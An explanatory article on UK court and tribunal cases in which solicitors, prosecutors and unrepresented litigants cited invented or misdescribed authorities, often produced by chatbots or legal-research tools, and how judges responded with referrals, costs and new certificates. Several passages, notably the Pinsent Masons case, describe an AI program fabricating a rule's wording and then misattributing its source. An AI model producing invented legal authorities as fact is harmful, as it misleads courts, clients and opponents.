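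The firm's senior solicitor, Zubair Rasheed, replied. He was also its compliance officer, responsible for ensuring that it followed the SRA's rules. He said that a "part-time trainee lawyer", Waheed Malik, had drafted the grounds under supervision. The tribunal then ordered the firm to show cause why its conduct should not be referred to the SRA. In response, Rasheed wrote that Malik had relied on an old template, practitioners' blogs and personal notes. He added that his own supervision had suffered because he was caring for his mother after a stroke.

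The hearing on 5 November, which Malik did not attend, undermined much of this account. Rasheed now called him a "very junior caseworker". When the judges asked whether the two men were related, Rasheed did not answer at first, then said that Malik was his brother. Malik had obtained a diploma in law fifteen or twenty years earlier and, according to Rasheed, practised at the Bar in Pakistan. He had probably spent three or four months at the firm, and his main job was legal compliance for a company that ran care homes. The medical evidence showed that their mother was in hospital in August, after the firm had filed the grounds, but not that she was ill in May or June.

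Rasheed also said that his staff could not use AI. The judges replied that anyone with access to Google has access to AI, and concluded that he had never warned his staff about using a public search engine for legal research. Yet the Upper Tribunal recorded that he had accepted that his brother had relied on AI-generated citations in this case.

The judges then tried to find out who had worked on Ms Munir's file. Rasheed had written the statement of facts and his brother had written the grounds. Another employee had completed the claim form and signed it in Rasheed's name. Rasheed could not say who, but said that a spreadsheet at the office would show who it was. The judges left the courtroom so that he could get it. When they returned, he handed up his laptop, but the spreadsheet did not list Ms Munir's case.

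He said that the firm removed cases six months after they closed, but this one had been live until August. He then suggested that it removed them four months after closure, and at another point six months after opening. Finally he said, with some conviction, that the firm had deleted the entry in March 2025, although by his own account Ms Munir had not approached the firm until April or May.

Without a reliable record, nobody could establish how many other clients' files contained Malik's work. Rasheed thought it might be two, three or four. Nor could anyone establish how many cases the old template had affected, because he had deleted it and could not say clearly what sort of document it was. He believed it might have affected one or two other judicial reviews, and said he had been searching the files "day and night". He had not mentioned any such search in his witness statement, and the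 judges worried that he was adjusting his answers to reduce their concern.

They accepted that he sincerely regretted what had happened and had an unblemished record over fifteen years of practice. They still referred him to the SRA for the false citations and for failing to supervise his brother "in this and an unknown number of other cases". They added that his oral evidence had strengthened the case for referral.

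### Why the supervisor may be more to blame

The judges regarded *Munir* as mainly a case about supervision. Supervisors must warn their staff about using non-specialist AI for legal research and drafting, and must check what those staff produce. Failure in either duty is likely to lead to a referral. The judges considered a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through "likely to be more culpable" than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. Both fail the tribunal, the public and the client, but the supervisor also fails to help the junior develop.

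The judges compared two qualified lawyers, one who does not check other people's work and one who does not check their own. Gatehouse Chambers at one point paraphrases this as saying that the supervisor is more culpable than the junior. The judges did not make that comparison, although Rasheed was the only person they referred.

The junior's training seems a weak reason for the ranking. A lawyer who copies an answer from a chatbot knows where it came from, while a supervisor may see only a competent-looking draft. In *Ayinde* the High Court suspected Forey, who wrote the grounds, of much worse conduct than it suspected of Amadigwe, who was responsible for the claim. The facts of *Munir* suggest a better reason. An unsupervised junior can put the same errors into every file they work on, and the judge reading those files relies on the solicitor whose name is on the form. The ruling also removes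 an excuse for supervisors. Rasheed's first letter attributed the false citations to the trainee, and the tribunal treated his use of that trainee as a further failing.

None of this requires new law, according to Gatehouse Chambers. Courts deciding negligence claims already ask whether a reasonably competent lawyer would have acted in the same way, and they can apply that test to work done with AI. On the chambers' analysis, a lawyer is likely to escape blame for unchecked AI output only if nobody could have verified it independently and it was reasonable to trust the tool. Case citations can almost always be verified, so they will rarely meet the first condition. The SRA is looking at the same weakness. *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* (Dino, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the regulator named supervision as one of the risks in solicitors'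 use of AI.

### A certificate for every authority

The claim form in *Munir* contained a statement of truth, a signed confirmation that a document's contents are true. It said that the applicant believed the "facts and matters" in the application and that the lawyer had authority to sign, but it did not mention legal authorities. The tribunal had rewritten the statement by the time of the decision.

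In the current form, the Upper Tribunal's *Application for judicial review* (2026), the legal representative also certifies three things about every authority cited in the form or in the documents attached to it:

- it exists
- a reader can find it using the citation provided
- it supports the proposition of law for which the lawyer cites it

A warning above the signature says that anyone who makes a false statement in the document without an honest belief in its truth may face contempt proceedings. The judges in *UK* and *Munir* added that a lawyer who signs the certificate in a case with false authorities should ordinarily expect a referral.

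A lawyer can confirm the first two points in minutes. The third takes longer and requires judgement, because competent lawyers often disagree about what a case decided. The judges presumably did not mean to refer everyone who loses an argument of that kind, and someone who honestly misreads a case is not in contempt. But without the third point, a lawyer could have signed truthfully even after citing *Dzineku-Liggison* by its correct number for a ruling it does not contain.

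The certificate leaves large gaps because it applies only to lawyers and covers only the documents that begin a judicial review. Applicants without a lawyer tick a different box, which confirms the facts but does not cover the law. EIN's *Upper Tribunal issues further stern warning for immigration practitioners on AI misuse*, a news report from an information service for immigration lawyers, describes both of the November cases as judicial reviews, but *Horleston* and *Y (China)* both appeared in grounds of appeal, so the new wording would have applied to neither. The tribunal said it would amend its other forms and directions in a similar way.

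*Munir* also raises a problem that better wording cannot solve, because an employee whom Rasheed could not identify had signed the form in his name. A certificate is a poor check if the named solicitor never sees it. It should at least simplify any later inquiry, because a named lawyer will have vouched for each case and the tribunal will not need a separate order to find out whom to ask. The judges introduced it to curb the rise in fictitious authorities, and the Civil Justice Council has since consulted on rules for AI in documents before the civil courts.

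The certificate covers law but not evidence. In October 2026 the Upper Tribunal warned that AI's ability to generate documents could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system" (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*).

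## Later cases against solicitors, barristers and prosecutors

Since 6 June 2025, judges in the civil and criminal courts have had the *Ayinde* guidance, which favours referral to a regulator and gives credit for a prompt and truthful explanation. They have applied both parts unevenly. Some lawyers were not referred, and those who admitted their mistakes have received limited credit.

### A draft that office staff signed

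On 10 July 2025, five weeks after *Ayinde*, the solicitors Gordon & Thompson applied to amend Gloriose Ndaryiyumvire's claim against Birmingham City University. They cited two non-existent cases on when a court should allow amendments, *Qureshi v Qureshi* [1998] 1 WLR 174 and *Z Ltd v A Ltd* [2011] EWCA Civ 110. Charman (2025) explained in *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University* that the first reference belongs to a case about compulsory purchase and the second to an asylum case.

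The university's solicitors could not find the cases and asked for copies from Raphael Newton, the solicitor whose name appeared under the statement of truth. He did not answer. On 14 July he filed a new application and asked the court to disregard the first. The district judge learned about the false citations at a hearing four days later and ordered him to explain them in writing. On 30 July she refused the amendment and struck out the whole claim. Newton maintained that the citations had not affected the outcome.

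In August Newton wrote that the research function in LEAP, the firm's case management software, had suggested the two cases, and that administrative staff had filed an unfinished draft by mistake. Judge Charman told him in early October that this left important matters unaddressed. Newton then added that he had been ill, had not read the document before it went out, and had not signed it. A member of staff had signed the statement of truth above his printed name, which the judge regarded as a very serious breach of the practice rules in itself.

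Newton still described *Qureshi* as "incorrectly cited". There is a real *Qureshi v Qureshi*, quite well known, about how a person loses a domicile of choice, but his own barrister effectively accepted that the case in the application did not exist. Newton also turned out not to have known about *Ayinde*. (The approved transcript of the ruling calls that case *Ayinde v London Borough of Hackney*. The council was Haringey. The neutral citation is correct, so a reader will still find the judgment, but the slip is a useful reminder that a wrong name alone is poor evidence of AI.)

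According to Hands in *Alexander Bradford secures wasted costs order against solicitor’s firm*, an account from the chambers of the university's barrister, the judge found Newton's explanation inadequate and ordered the firm to pay wasted costs on the indemnity basis. Under the indemnity basis, any doubt about the size of the bill is resolved in favour of the side receiving the money.

Judge Charman did not refer Newton separately to the SRA. According to Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*, this was because administrative staff had put the false material before the court and the SRA would hear about the costs order anyway. The Law Gazette quotes the judge as calling the episode "in substance a failure of management at the firm".

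The second reason is practical and reasonable. The first is generous to Newton, since a solicitor is accountable for work that others do for him, and Newton accepted that he should have reviewed the document. A month later, in *Munir*, the Upper Tribunal was much stricter with a solicitor who had let someone else's false citations through.

### Real cases with the wrong numbers

LEAP also features in a West Midlands case that began as a small claim about the return of goods. Sabrena Rodney lost in October 2025, and her solicitors, AML Legal, filed grounds of appeal, a skeleton argument and a list of authorities.

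All the cases in them seem to exist. But the solicitors cited *C v C* with the number of a family case about the control of court documents, and for two propositions it does not support. They gave *Grace v Black Horse* the number of a claim against the Home Secretary by someone else called Grace. Two other genuine cases had nothing to do with the appeal.

Leftover text made it fairly plain that a chatbot had probably produced the material. The list of authorities included "Relevance: your client was a litigant in person", which is how a chatbot might address a lawyer. Elsewhere a sentence began "Your case contained disputed facts", and the grounds had the placeholder "pp [ref]" where page numbers should have been.

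The opposing barrister noticed the citations and called them "deeply troubling". AML Legal's side then brought in a barrister, who wrote a replacement skeleton argument with a note at the start acknowledging the inaccurate citations. This was more open than Newton's silent substitution but incomplete, because the grounds and the list of authorities remained in the new bundle of appeal papers.

In March 2026 the judge ordered the firm's two solicitors to explain. Mahmood Hussain (a different solicitor from the Mr Hussain in *Al-Haroun*), who had qualified in 1995, said no judge had ever criticised his conduct and took full responsibility. A paralegal had used electronic research tools, including LEAP's, to summarise possible authorities. Hussain had meant the summaries to be working notes and read them without checking that the cases were right.

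Kossar Qureshi, the firm's director, said that she had played no part in the documents and that the software had automatically inserted her name in the skeleton argument. The judge found this hard to accept. Her name was at the end, where an author would sign, and was missing from most of the documents. She had also signed the email enclosing the first appeal bundle to the court. She asked to be excused from the hearing, and the judge eventually agreed on medical grounds. Both solicitors produced certificates for an Open University course on generative AI, dated four days before the hearing.

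In *Mrs Sabrena Rodney v Gee’z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, Grimshaw (2026) gave his ruling aloud on 23 April and ordered a transcript to be published. He accepted that Hussain's explanation and remorse were genuine. Hussain asked him not to make a referral, arguing that everyone had learned from the experience, but Grimshaw referred both solicitors and the firm to the SRA. He said that a simple check would have exposed the errors and that Hussain had signed a statement of truth on one of the documents.

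The explanation was still one of nine reasons Grimshaw gave for not starting contempt proceedings or sending the matter to the High Court judge who handles *Hamid* cases. Others were the apologies, the fact that the cases existed, and the small effect on the appeal. He was less clear about how blameworthy the conduct was. At one point he called it "a reckless disregard for ensuring accuracy", and at another he thought the solicitors had probably been negligent. The difference matters because negligence alone cannot be contempt.

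### Pinsent Masons' two letters

The Pinsent Masons case provides the fullest record of how false law reached a judge, because the firm handed over its junior solicitor's conversations with an AI program. An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and the application was for a single order transferring all of the practitioner's cases to a successor. Nobody opposes these applications, and judges usually deal with them on paper. Judge Mullen noticed that the draft order would also release the practitioner from liability as a liquidator, and in March 2026 he asked what power the court had to do that.

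According to Mullen (2026), in *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith*, the junior solicitor, whom he calls Lawyer A, put the question to the program that the firm was piloting. It cited rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is actually about inspecting court files. Lawyer A typed "what about 12.37?", the rule named on the application, and the program's next answer was that rule 12.37(5) expressly covered release. When Lawyer A asked for the exact words, it produced a quotation with two sub-paragraphs, followed by a warning to check it on the government's legislation website. The real rule 12.37(5) only restricts who may apply.

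Lawyer A emailed the quotation to the senior associate, Samantha Poulton, without mentioning AI. She had once looked for such a power and found none, and assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed. The partner, Steven Cottee, assumed the quotation was genuine and replied that the letter to the court looked "good to go". Poulton then gave the letter only a cursory review because Cottee had already approved it.

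Lawyer A meanwhile asked the program again for the text of the rule. The program failed to retrieve it, and then wrongly gave Lawyer A's own message as the source of the quotation. Lawyer A now described the words as "more a paraphrase". In its last reply, at 2.42pm on 30 March, the program strongly recommended checking the official text, or at least removing the quotation marks and rewording the passage. Nine minutes later Lawyer A sent the letter without the quotation marks, but with the invented rule still in italics after the words "provides as follows".

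There was no opposing party to notice the problem. Judge Mullen looked up the rule himself on the legislation website and in a textbook, and searched the rest of the rules for the wording. On 14 April the court asked the firm where the wording came from.

Lawyer A went back to the program and pasted in the full text of the real rule. The program replied that the quoted wording did not exist and that the honest response was to admit this frankly and withdraw the point. A later draft contained an unreserved apology, which Lawyer A had the program remove. Poulton asked where the text had come from, and Lawyer A agreed that it was a summary. Poulton replied that the letter should therefore call it "a summary conclusion drawn from X Y and Z", and should apologise. Lawyer A pasted her message into the program word for word, and the program supplied provisions to replace X, Y and Z.

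Nobody showed the second letter to Cottee. Mullen was "astonished" by it because it appeared untruthful. After a hearing on 18 May, he accepted that Poulton and Cottee had by then given frank accounts in their witness statements and had not meant to mislead him.

Pinsent Masons reported itself to the SRA. The court made no referral of its own, but came close to doing so because the firm's report had left out Lawyer A's name. After the hearing Lawyer A emailed the SRA to identify themselves, and the judge was then satisfied that the regulator had everyone's details. He ordered the firm to send the SRA his judgment within two working days, and listed the questions he particularly wanted the regulator to explore, including whether Lawyer A had honestly believed what was in each letter.

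The judge had considered contempt proceedings against Lawyer A. He wrote that the conversations after 30 March "might be read as an attempt to create a cover story", but that they could also have come from someone who had left all the thinking to a machine and did not realise that no reasoning lay behind the invented rule. Lawyer A had typed that "we dont want to mislead". The judge thought it disproportionate to go further, given the limited harm, Lawyer A's inexperience and the SRA's involvement. He also chose not to name Lawyer A, because that would have required another round of submissions. The judgment therefore names the two supervisors but not Lawyer A, whose conduct troubled him most.

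### The Crown Prosecution Service

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales and represents foreign courts seeking extradition. In the first of its two cases, it acted for two Romanian courts. One sought a woman who had sold fireworks without a licence, and the other sought a man whose offences included smuggling cigarettes.

A person already convicted abroad can be extradited only if the sentence is at least four months. Both appeals depended on whether the four-month minimum applies to the total sentence or to the sentence for each offence. The House of Lords had held in *Pilecki v Poland* (2008) that it applies to the total, and the appellants argued that this decision was no longer good law.

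On 3 June 2025, three days before *Ayinde*, the CPS filed a document citing two supposed High Court decisions, *Vlad v Romania* (2017) and *Jeziorski v Poland* (2019), to show that courts had continued to apply *Pilecki*. Neither case exists, as Sweeting (2026) recorded in a postscript to his judgment of 8 July in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*. A junior barrister for the Romanian courts repeated the citations in a second document nine days after the first. No one had noticed by September, when another judge gave permission to appeal. The invented cases concerned the point in dispute, but the Romanian side did not need them in the end.

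By early February 2026, junior counsel on the Romanian side had failed to find the two cases and had told the CPS. The written argument of 2 February omitted them without explanation. The appellants' lawyers, who had also searched for the cases, emailed the CPS the next day and then sent a formal letter. The CPS admitted the error the day after that letter, and its barristers apologised to the court before the hearing on 10 February.

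The CPS gave a fuller explanation in a letter on 3 March. It thought that AI had probably produced the citations, but it mainly blamed the lawyer who had failed to check the document. Managers had checked 78 of that lawyer's other cases and found nothing similar. In the letter, the CPS also wrongly assumed that its own barristers had missed the problem until the other side raised it, and Mr Justice Sweeting repeated this mistake in his draft judgment. The CPS corrected it on 9 June and apologised a second time.

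Sweeting accepted the apology and the assurance that nobody had meant to mislead the court. The errors had come to light before the hearing, so they did not affect the argument or the result. He set out the facts because a similar error could have serious consequences in other circumstances. His postscript goes no further, and does not mention *Ayinde* or a referral. Under the *Ayinde* guidance, public criticism is enough on its own only in exceptional circumstances, and he did not explain what was exceptional about this case.

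In the second CPS case, the false citation was in a prosecutor's record of a decision. A boy accused of raping his sister when he was 11 and she was seven asked the High Court to overturn the decision to continue prosecuting him. The record referred three times to *R v J*, the non-existent decision of 2024. In a witness statement of 15 October 2026, the prosecutor wrote that this was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a genuine House of Lords decision from 2009. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the boy's lawyers responded with a new ground of challenge, arguing that the principles she had attributed to *R v J* were not in *JTB* either, and were wrong.

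Lord Justice Holgate and Mr Justice Wall acknowledged the criticisms of her statement and called the matter "unsatisfactory", but were "firm" that it did not affect the outcome. The outcome depended on whether any of the principles was wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. They held the new ground unarguable and dismissed the claim.

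Here the court accepted the argument that the law was right even if the case cited for it was not. It was right to do so, because it was deciding whether the prosecution could lawfully continue, which is a separate question from whether the prosecutor had behaved properly. The judges did not explain how *R v J* had got into the record or indicate any action over it, as Rose points out.

Lee added *DPP v Micura*, a separate case that also names the Director of Public Prosecutions, to his list on 28 October 2026, a day before the judgment on the boy's claim. He cautions that a case's inclusion on the list does not establish that anybody used AI or behaved badly.

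### Two High Court disputes in the Guardian's report

Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) summarises two more High Court cases involving lawyers, which the Guardian described in November 2026. Two Nigerian oil companies were in dispute over $21 million (£16 million), and a barrister built an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The judge in the dispute warned of "the dangers of relying on the product of AI without verification". Bot Mutiny does not name the companies or the barrister, and reports no explanation or penalty.

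The other dispute, between tax lawyers, involved non-existent cases, and the judge called the use of "generative AI hallucinations" "unacceptable". It was probably the barrister Setu Kamal's claim against the tax lawyer and campaigner Dan Neidle, though this identification is based only on the description.

Good Law Project's *Fake law* (2026) gives Neidle's side of that case. Neidle had called a tax avoidance scheme "nonsense", and the scheme named Kamal as its "legal partner". Kamal, who denied advising on it, sued him for £8 million in August 2025 and relied on three cases to suggest that Neidle's defence was untenable. Good Law Project, a campaign group that supported Neidle in court, alleges that Kamal was relying on fake cases from ChatGPT, but this is not a judge's finding.

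### Did a full explanation lead to lighter treatment?

| Case | What was false, and how it got in | Who noticed | Explanation | What the court did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ndaryiyumvire*, October 2025 | Two non-existent cases, from LEAP according to the solicitor | The opponent | In two parts, and inadequate | Wasted costs against the firm; no separate referral of the solicitor |
| *Rodney*, April 2026 | Real cases with wrong numbers or no relevance, from a paralegal's use of research tools | The opponent | Full from one solicitor, partly doubtful from the other | Referred both solicitors and the firm |
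| *Cork*, May 2026 | An invented insolvency rule, from the firm's AI program | The judge | Misleading at first, then frank | Public criticism; relied on the firm's report of itself |
| *Tobosaru*, July 2026 | Two non-existent cases, probably from AI | Lawyers on both sides | Quick admission once challenged; one later correction | Accepted the apology and published the facts |
| *LYC*, October 2026 | A non-existent case in a prosecutor's record; the court did not establish how | Not reported | The prosecutor had meant another case | Called it unsatisfactory; indicated no action |
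| Nigerian oil companies, reported November 2026 | A ruling that AI invented | Not reported | Not reported | Warned about unverified AI; no penalty reported |
| Tax lawyers, reported November 2026 | Non-existent cases, from AI | Not reported | Not reported | Called the use of hallucinations unacceptable; no penalty reported |

A full explanation did not always prevent a referral. The judge referred Mahmood Hussain even though he gave a contrite account and the cases he had cited existed. Newton's account was late and inadequate, and his cases did not exist, but the judge did not refer him separately. Admitting the error had not prevented a referral in *Al-Haroun* either. Pinsent Masons and the immigration adviser in *UK* reported themselves and the court did not refer them, but this made little difference because the regulator already had the case.

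Candour seems to do more to stop things from getting worse. Grimshaw counted the solicitors' explanation among his reasons against contempt, and Mullen gave Poulton and Cottee credit for their frank statements. The strongest evidence that candour helps comes near the end of the Pinsent Masons judgment, where the judge wrote that if the firm had answered his question with the true reason and a proper apology, he might have decided that no harm had been done and required only payment of the clients' costs. That outcome was hypothetical, however, and would have been more lenient than the *Ayinde* guidance suggests.

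Neither CPS judgment reports a penalty, although one case involved a fairly quick admission and the other an explanation that left the court dissatisfied. The false citations did not affect the result in either case, but that cannot be the whole reason, because those in *Rodney* made little difference to that appeal either. It is hard to see why a firm that misnumbered real cases was referred to the SRA when the CPS, which cited two imaginary ones, apparently was not. Part of the answer may be procedural. Judges Charman, Grimshaw and Mullen each held a hearing about the lawyers' conduct, whereas the CPS errors came up in cases that the judges had to decide on other points.

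None of these cases shows how a court would treat a really prompt explanation, such as one from a lawyer who found their own mistake and wrote to the judge the same day. In the four where the order of events is clear, somebody else raised the problem before the lawyers told the court about it. Newton replaced his application and ignored the request for copies. The CPS side dropped its two cases without comment.

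Such a lawyer might never appear in a published judgment. If Judge Mullen had received an honest reply in April, he might well have made the order and written nothing. The misleading reply led to a judgment of 96 paragraphs. Published cases therefore probably understate how much candour helps, by an unknown amount. The two County Court rulings are public only because the judges ordered transcripts, so they may not be typical of that court. The seven cases also differ in too many other ways, including the judge, the number of false citations and whether there was an opponent, for a comparison to isolate the effect of an explanation.

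## People without lawyers

Litigants in person have no professional duty to check a citation, and may not know that anyone can look up a case. They account for 64 of the 100 entries on Lee's UK list, according to a provisional count that includes lawyers representing themselves.

The *Ayinde* guidance is about lawyers, so it is of limited help with people who represent themselves, known as litigants in person. Judges cannot refer them to a regulator or make wasted costs orders against them. Ordinary costs orders are therefore the main option between a public rebuke and the most severe steps, which are striking out the case or starting contempt proceedings.

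### Mrs Harber's question

Felicity Harber disposed of a property and did not tell HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, that she owed capital gains tax. The tax was £16,326 and the penalty was £3,265, according to the Law Gazette. In 2023 she asked the First-tier Tribunal to cancel the penalty, arguing that her mental health, or her ignorance of the law, was a reasonable excuse. She supplied summaries of nine earlier decisions, which she said came from "a friend in a solicitor's office". In all nine summaries the taxpayer had won, five times on mental health grounds, according to Legal Futures' *Litigant unwittingly put fake cases generated by AI before tribunal*.

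The tribunal searched its own website and others and found none of the nine cases. When it asked whether a system such as ChatGPT had produced them, she said that was "possible". She then asked how the tribunal could be confident that HMRC's cases were genuine. It replied that HMRC had supplied the full text of each judgment, which anyone could also read on free websites such as BAILII. The High Court later summarised the case and noted that she had been unaware of those websites.

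Mrs Harber did not know that there was anything to check her case summaries against. Any lawyer would have known, including the one in *Mata*. Judge Anne Redston accepted that Mrs Harber had not known the summaries were false. *False citations*, from the Society for Computers and Law, calls this the first reported UK decision to find that an AI system had created a litigant's cases.

### The couple who won and lost their costs

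Birgitte and Karsten Olsen set up a renewable energy company in Denmark in 2003 and guaranteed its bank loans. The company failed, and in August 2013 a Danish court held them liable for about €5.8 million plus 1.25 million kroner. They were already living in England. Cornelius explains in *Foreign judgments part 1* that the creditor, Finansiel Stabilitet, waited almost all of the ten years allowed for enforcement before asking the High Court to register the judgment. The court did so on the last possible day.

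The Olsens appealed without a lawyer on the record, though with some informal legal help. They relied on *Flynn v Breitenbach* [2020] EWCA Civ 1336, a case that does not exist, and put a two-page summary of it in their bundle of authorities. According to Leathes Prior, they told the court that the summary came from the internal databases of a "European business network" of law firms and three major banks.

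Nobody established whether AI was involved, though Cornelius thinks it likely. Mr Justice Kerr thought the summary read like the work of a lawyer who knew the relevant European rules but whose first language was not English. That sounds more like a human helper than a chatbot, because chatbots usually write fluent English, but the helper could have used a chatbot.

Kerr considered summoning the couple for contempt but decided against it "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly". He did not think any judge could be sure, to the criminal standard, that they knew the summary was a fake. They might have known, but the court could not make them say who had supplied it, so that person stayed anonymous. Kerr also took into account that the couple were 63 and 67, unemployed and living on universal credit, and had otherwise behaved properly. The summary was so obviously inauthentic that it had gained them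 nothing. Even so, Cornelius reports, the judge indicated that litigants in person cannot expect different treatment in checking that their authorities are authentic.

The Olsens then won on a different point. The registration was valid, but the Danish judgment expired at midnight that day, so the creditor could not enforce it. The loser normally pays the winner's costs, but in the High Court's *Birgitte Wagner Olsen & Anor v Finansiel Stabilitet A/S (Consequential Matters)* (2025), Kerr refused to award the couple any costs for the appeal, partly because their documents were long and repetitive and partly because of *Flynn*. He called citing it "bad misconduct", even assuming they did not know it was false. The false citation had lengthened the hearing and forced the creditor to consider its position, and Kerr had needed to investigate it and consider contempt.

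This may have cost the couple less than it seems. Kerr wrote that he would have cut the hours they claimed substantially in any event, and he made no order for them to pay the creditor's costs of the appeal, though they still owed £12,500 from the earlier stage. He gave them the benefit of the doubt about what they knew, but still held them responsible for the trouble they had caused.

### A litigant who used to be a solicitor

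Venkateshwarlu Bandla also represented himself, but he had qualified as a solicitor in 2007. Ten years later the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck him off for dishonestly declaring that his firm had insurance and for abandoning the firm. He had 21 days to appeal but did so in October 2024, more than seven years late, and blamed a mental illness from which he had since recovered.

The High Court's *Venkateshwarlu Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2025) lists eight supporting documents that Bandla filed, totalling 109 pages. The SRA reported that it could not find 27 of the cases in his grounds of appeal and skeleton argument. Mr Justice Fordham thought that the SRA had wrongly criticised two of them, a real case with a misspelt name and a real case attributed to the wrong court, which left 25. The SRA's solicitors had also compiled copies of the 53 cases Bandla cited that do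 exist.

The first of the false cases, *R (Smith) v Parole Board* [2005] EWCA Civ 188, seemed to suit Bandla's argument closely. In it, the Court of Appeal had supposedly called for flexibility towards someone with a mental disorder who challenged a decision out of time. Bandla had told the judge that he wrote a summary of one of the cases he cited after reading the judgment. Asked about *Smith*, he said that he had neither written the summary nor read the case. He denied using AI and said he had searched Google for "case law in support of mental health problems". He said he had never "double-verified" the results, and later accepted that he had never checked them at all. That search could well have returned an AI summary, but Fordham made no finding about the source.

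Fordham struck out the grounds of appeal as an abuse of the court's process in response to the false citations, but this did not change the outcome. The judge had already refused to extend the deadline, for reasons unconnected with the citations, and that was enough to end the appeal. The costs order had more practical effect. Bandla had to pay £24,727.20 on the indemnity basis, partly to mark the court's disapproval of the fake authorities.

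*Bandla* only weakly supports striking out an ordinary litigant's case over a fictitious citation, because Fordham gave weight to Bandla's legal background and to his failure to withdraw or explain the cases. A Missouri appeal court went further in *Kruse v Karlen* (2024), dismissing a litigant's appeal because his brief contained multiple fake citations. The High Court included *Kruse* among the foreign cases in its appendix to *Ayinde*.

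### Better prompts or better checking?

Bodrul Zzaman used AI to help write his case against a bill for the high income child benefit charge, a tax on better-off families that receive child benefit. The First-tier Tribunal dismissed his appeal in *Bodrul Zzaman v The Commissioners for HMRC*, dated 3 April 2025. None of the cases he cited "materially assisted" him. According to Ross Martin's *AI fails to help taxpayer in HICBC appeal*, from a tax information website, the tribunal could not locate some of them but did not think any were fictitious.

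The tribunal told litigants to check AI output and any authorities in it carefully. It warned that there was "no reliable way" to stop the tools from producing plausible errors, but thought litigants could reduce the danger in five ways:

- writing clear prompts
- asking the tool to cite specific paragraphs of each authority
- checking that the tool has access to live internet data
- asking it not to answer if it is not sure
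- asking it about the shortcomings of their own case

Two months later, in *Ayinde*, the High Court rejected the last two steps as safeguards and insisted on checking against a real source. It did not comment on the other three.

Both courts want litigants to check a chatbot's answers, so they disagree less than some summaries imply. They differ over whether telling a chatbot to be careful helps, and neither had tested this. A chatbot gave Kalai and colleagues three wrong birthdays despite a similar instruction, which supports the High Court's view. Models now vary greatly in how often they decline to answer, so the instruction may work better with some than others. But someone using a chatbot at home cannot tell which answers it should have withheld.

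Asking for paragraph numbers is the most useful of the five suggestions because it speeds up the check, though a chatbot can produce a false paragraph number too. Asking about the weaknesses of a case is also worthwhile because it might have shown Mr Zzaman before the hearing that his argument was poor, but it won't expose a fake authority.

The High Court's safeguard would have worked for Mrs Harber, who needed only to search a website for nine case names. It would have helped Mr Zzaman less, because he would have found the cases and then had to work out that they did not help him. That takes legal skill, which the people the High Court was writing for are supposed to have.

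### An explanation in ordinary language

Marc Gunnarsson, another taxpayer, used AI after a tribunal asked him for a document that lawyers normally write. He had persuaded the First-tier Tribunal that he was entitled to coronavirus support payments for the self-employed, and HMRC appealed. Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer’s failed appeal against HMRC* gives the sum as £12,918.

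A litigant without a lawyer did not file a skeleton argument. According to *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI*, published by ICAS, the Scottish chartered accountants' institute, the Upper Tribunal explained to him in ordinary language what one might include. He then sent a draft that relied on three fictitious First-tier Tribunal decisions, including *Patel v HMRC* [2023] UKFTT 138 (TC). HMRC noticed that the decisions were fictitious, although he had filed the draft only the day before the hearing.

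In *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (23 July 2025), the Upper Tribunal found for HMRC, holding that Gunnarsson did not qualify for the payments because he had worked through a limited company. The judges did not consider him "highly culpable". He had no legal training and might not have understood that the material was "not simply unreliable but fictitious" (quoted in ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case*). They warned that they might impose sanctions in future on a party or representative who misuses AI.

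The distinction between unreliable and fictitious information is useful because most people have learned to expect mistakes on the internet, but far fewer would expect a computer program to make up a court decision, complete with a reference number.

### *Elden*, and who wrote the skeleton argument

Gary Elden had no part in preparing the faulty skeleton argument in his tax appeal. The First-tier Tribunal's *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) records that his accountants, Strauss Phillips & Co, supplied it in his name. They are chartered accountants regulated by the ICAEW, the institute for England and Wales. The case can look like another litigant's mistake because Elden argued it himself. Greenberg Traurig's guide describes the skeleton argument simply as the appellant's.

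Mr Elden was disputing about £189,000 in capital gains tax and some smaller income tax bills. HMRC asked the tribunal to strike out his appeal because he and the accountants had repeatedly missed deadlines. The skeleton argument cited five real cases to show that striking out should be a last resort. Judge Allatt examined three:

| Case | The accountants' summary | What the case is about |
|---|---|---|
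| *Atlantic Electronics* | Delay is not enough for striking out unless it prevents a fair hearing | Whether to admit extra evidence from two witnesses in a VAT fraud appeal |
| *Leeds City Council* | A tribunal must weigh the default against the effect of denying a hearing on the merits | Whether HMRC could claim costs after applying four working days late |
| *Hok* | HMRC had applied to strike out, and the tribunal said that this should not be done lightly | Whether a tribunal can cancel fixed penalties for late payroll returns because they are unfair |

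The judge was confident that "no human being competent to summarise case law" could have produced the summary of *Hok*. At the hearing, speaking through Mr Elden, the accountants neither confirmed nor denied using AI. They admitted it in November 2025, after seeing a draft of the decision, but insisted that their summaries were accurate.

On 6 December the accountants withdrew the passages on *Hok* and *Atlantic Electronics* and blamed a late editing error. They said someone had accidentally replaced the name of a genuine strike-out case, *Biguzzi v Rank Leisure*, with the other two. But HMRC was not involved in *Biguzzi*, so swapping the names could not explain why the summary said HMRC had applied to strike out. The accountants said someone had also edited the wording to match the new names. The judge thought this explanation lacked "full coherence".

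The judge found that the failure to check amounted to professional incompetence by any regulated person or firm involved, and thought that the handling of the appeal up to the hearing would have fully justified striking it out. But Mr Elden had come to the hearing and promised to meet his deadlines, and there was still time to put things right. The judge let the appeal continue, on condition that his next skeleton argument included:

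- the full judgment in every case it cited
- direct quotations from those judgments, with paragraph numbers
- a short account of what each case was about and why it was relevant
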